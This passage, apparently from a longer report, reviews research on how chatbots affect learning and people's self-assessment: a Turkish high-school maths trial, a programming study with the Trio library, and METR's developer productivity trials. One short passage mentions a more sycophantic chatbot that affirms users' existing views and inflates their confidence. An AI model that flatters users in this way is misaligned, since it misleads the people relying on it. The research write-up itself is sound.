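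Reminding users that a chatbot isn't human could also hurt them if the reminder comes just after they have confided in it. They might feel rejected, much as the user in Zhu's study did when an update made their companion more distant. This is a conjecture, and a predictable notice from the app is probably less upsetting than a sudden change in the companion's personality.

Making chatbots less relationship-seeking would affect every conversation, including short ones. Kirk and colleagues found that people grew to like the more reserved versions over the month and considered them just as helpful. But a very cold chatbot may not be good for people either. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0 to 3.5% for the other versions.

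## A school mathematics trial and the feeling of having learned

People can come to depend on a chatbot for thinking as well as for comfort. Some Claude users Anthropic interviewed feared losing skills this way, and a school trial in Turkey gives that fear some support. The trial also suggests that students who learn less because of a chatbot may not notice.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani et al., 2024) describes a field experiment with nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classes at one high school. The journal *PNAS* published the study in 2025, but the experiment took place in autumn 2023 and used GPT-4, which is now an old model.

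Students in grades 9 to 11 had four 90-minute sessions covering about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students solved practice problems, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem, and both parts counted towards the students' grades. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three ways of practising:

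- **No chatbot:** students used their textbook and notes.
- **Plain chatbot:** students could also ask GPT-4, which had an instruction to help them solve the problem.
- **Tutor version:** students used the same model, but it also had the correct solution, a list of common mistakes from teachers, and an instruction to give hints and never the full solution.

### Scores with and without the chatbot

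The table shows average scores out of 100, after adjusting for students' earlier grades and other differences.

| Way of practising | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 (48% higher) | 26.7 (17% lower) |
| Tutor version | 64.5 (127% higher) | 31.7 (no significant difference) |

The plain chatbot therefore helped students while they had it and left them worse off than if they had never used it. Having a laptop can't explain the loss, because students with the tutor version had laptops too.

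The estimated loss was 5.4 points out of 100, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 10 points. An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, also reports the unadjusted comparison that the researchers had registered in advance, which found a loss of 3.5 points, or about 11%.

The exam came straight after the practice, so the trial can't show how long the loss lasts. *The Wrong Test* (2026), a blog article on how schools measure learning, cites two studies of what happens after students stop using AI. In one, students who had used it had lost their advantage three weeks later. In the other, students who had relied on AI did worse work without it than students who had never had it.

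### Why practice taught less

When the researchers asked the plain chatbot for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. But it doesn't seem to have harmed students by teaching them its mistakes, because they did no worse on an exam problem if the chatbot's reasoning had often been wrong on the matching practice problem.

The evidence fits better with students copying the chatbot's answers. The chatbot's arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as its reasoning errors did, although high-school students could have caught many of the arithmetic errors by working through the solution. Requests such as "What is the answer?" made up 31% of students' first messages about a problem. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students used the chatbot as a "crutch" and missed the practice they needed.

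Today's chatbots make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, which would probably raise practice scores further. Greater accuracy is less likely to prevent the loss, because students can copy a right answer as easily as a wrong one. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* (2026), a meta-analysis, found that the model version made no significant difference to learning, but it discusses only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the finding is weak evidence about current models.

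### What the students believed

After each exam, students rated how much they had learned and how well they had done. Those who had practised with the plain chatbot gave about the same ratings as those without a chatbot, although they had done worse on the exam. Those who had practised with the tutor version rated their performance higher than students without a chatbot did, although they had not done better. The difference in ratings was small. If one student were picked at random from each of these two groups, the student from the tutor group would have the higher self-rating about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

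Judging what one knows is part of metacognition, the monitoring of one's own thinking. People often judge by how easy a task feels, which is usually sensible, since someone who solves equations without effort has probably learned how. Ease is no longer a good guide when it comes from a chatbot's help. The student finds out what they can do alone only when they work without the chatbot.

Bastani and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the results for the plain chatbot can be explained without it. Exam scores varied so much between students (the standard deviation was 28 points) that no student could have noticed a loss of five. Each student saw one score and never learned what they would have scored after practising alone. The researchers found the loss by comparing classes. Teachers can make similar comparisons, which may be one reason more teachers than students in Anthropic's interviews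 said they had seen skills decline.

The tutor group is better evidence that assistance can distort people's judgment, because these students overrated their performance on an exam they took without help. During practice, they had scored more than twice as high as the control group, and they may have expected that success to carry over to the exam.

AI doesn't always make people worse at judging their own understanding. In *Effects of Artificial Intelligence Generated Study Tools on Learning and Metacomprehension*, Klopukh (2026) found that AI-generated study materials did not improve test scores compared with rereading, but did help people judge somewhat more accurately how well they had understood a text. Perhaps this is because readers still have to do the learning themselves when they use study materials.

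### Programmers learning a new library

In a more recent experiment at Anthropic, people had a better sense of what they had missed. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Everyone could search the web, and half could also ask an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution. All of them then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

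The programmers with AI scored 50% on average, and those without it scored 67%. This gap of 17 percentage points is much larger than the 17% fall in the school trial, which was a relative fall equal to about five points. The gap was about 0.74 standard deviations for the programmers and 0.2 for the students. Anthropic reports that the group with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

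The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The median programmer with AI ran into one error during the tasks, compared with three for the median programmer without it. Shen and Tamkin think people learned from fixing these errors themselves.

The researchers watched screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time in minutes |
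|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 24% | 31 |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |

These groups are tiny, and people chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been more interested in Trio. But the table shows why finished work is a poor measure of learning. Two people could have the assistant write the code and hand in the same program, yet score very differently on the quiz if only one of them then asked about the code.

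Programmers who used AI found the tasks easier than those who didn't, but unlike the students in Turkey, they also reported having learned less. Some regretted not paying more attention, and one wrote that they felt "lazy". They may have noticed because the gap was larger and because they answered after a quiz on material they had seen minutes before. Nobody asked them to estimate their scores, so it's unclear whether they knew how much they had missed.

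### Developers who misjudged their speed

Experienced people can also misjudge what AI does for them. In 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, published a trial in which 16 experienced software developers worked on their own open-source projects. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developers could use AI. According to Fortune, the developers expected AI to speed them up. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but Dubach (2026) notes that the developers believed it had made them 20% faster.

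That trial is out of date because it tested the tools of early 2025. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's second attempt, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the first trial, and 4% less for the 47 new developers. Neither result was statistically significant.

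The researchers believe these figures understate the benefit. Many developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who joined, 30 to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. These were probably the people and the tasks that AI helps most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put some people off. The researchers think it likely that AI was speeding developers up by early 2026, but call their data "very weak evidence" of the size of the speedup.

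In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The study was a pilot and had no group working without AI.

Whether people have become better at judging the benefit is a separate question. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Respondents' estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. METR distinguishes speed from value because people may use AI for work that would otherwise not have been worth doing, such as an elaborate dashboard for a small project.

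Some of these answers appear to have been too high. Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR could examine the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the increase. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial. They may have corrected for a real bias or overcorrected.

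According to METR, the 2025 trial is the only study that has compared developers' estimates with measured results for the same people on the same measure. The slowdown has probably ended, but nobody knows whether the gap of roughly 40 percentage points between developers' estimates and the measured results has closed.

A developer's own speed can also differ from the whole team's. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events at 718 firms and found that AI raised coding productivity more than it raised output. After firms adopted AI agents, colleagues took longer to review code and sent a larger share of it back for changes. The person who wrote the code with AI may notice the time they saved but not the extra time spent on review and changes.

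### Accepting answers without checking them

Both the copied homework and the delegated code involve accepting an answer without thinking it through, which some people call "cognitive surrender". FutureEd uses the term in an article on *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper. A researcher interviewed for the article worries that the habit extends from word problems to "writing, science, everything".

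Confidence can rise even when answers don't improve, as it did in Batista and Griffiths's number puzzle and with Conlon and Schwardmann's more sycophantic chatbot. In both experiments the chatbot tended to support what people already thought, whereas the students in Turkey often had no answer of their own and took the chatbot's.

People may also give up sooner once they are used to help. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports both effects. If so, students miss practice as well as knowledge, because they may stop after one failed attempt instead of trying again.

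### Whether losing a skill matters

People have handed skills over to machines before, often without much harm. Typing has made neat handwriting less important, and calculators have done the same for long division. If students will always have a chatbot, their practice scores with it are arguably a better measure of what they can do than an exam without it.

This is a good argument for some skills. One developer told METR that working without AI was like crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. That developer relies on AI but may still be able to program without it. METR's trials measured speed, so they can't show whether experienced developers have lost any ability. Wang and Kantarcioglu distinguish between experts whose skills decay and learners who never acquire them, and the trials with students and programmers provide evidence only about learners.

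The argument fails if the user has to check the tool's work. Bastani and colleagues point out that a calculator is reliable, whereas their chatbot was wrong about half the time and students either couldn't tell or didn't make the effort. This objection has weakened for school mathematics as models have improved, but people can still need the skill on the rare occasions when a tool fails. Bastani and colleagues give the example of autopilot, which US aviation regulators advised pilots to use less so that they could still fly when it failed.

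Software has a similar problem. As AI writes more code, people spend more time reviewing it, and the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment lost most on finding errors, the skill that reviewing requires. A company that lets its junior staff delegate everything to AI may later have nobody who can check the code.

The argument also fails if other skills depend on the one being skipped. A student who never learns to rearrange an equation will struggle to follow a physics lesson, even with a chatbot on the desk, and may not know what to ask it. And sometimes the tool is unavailable, as in an exam, a job interview or an outage.

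None of this shows that AI is making people less skilled in general, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explicitly does not claim that AI is eroding learning at scale. It points out that experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, and that companies' usage data, which cover millions of people, don't show what anyone has learned.

### Designs that preserved learning

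The tutor version in Turkey prevented nearly all of the loss by withholding the solution. Students using it sent more messages than those using the plain chatbot and spent 13% more time with it. By the fourth session, their most common opening message was an attempt at an answer. They still did no better on the exam than students with only a textbook. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Tech & Learning that he had expected them to do better.

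Other AI tutors have done better. KQED reports that in a trial with fewer than 200 Harvard physics students, also in autumn 2023, students learned more than twice as much with an AI tutor in their dorm as in their usual class, and in less time. The students were unusually strong, and the trial compared the tutor with a class, not with studying alone. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, an experiment with 274 people, those who got hints written by ChatGPT improved by 17% on mathematics problems, compared with about 2% for those without help. Hints written by human tutors did not produce significantly different gains from ChatGPT's.

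Making help slightly harder to get may also reduce overuse. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help available, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it was easier to get, and those who asked did worse afterwards. People who found the puzzles difficult were probably more likely to ask, so the help may not explain the whole difference.

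The effect of AI may depend on the learner as well as the design. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. In general, users whose practice showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, but this was not the case among those who had qualified for elite contests where AI is banned. The best programmers may use AI to practise more effectively, or the contests may select people who do.

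ChatGPT and Claude now offer learning modes meant to build understanding, but users generally have to choose them, and the students in Turkey who learned least gave no sign of knowing they needed one.
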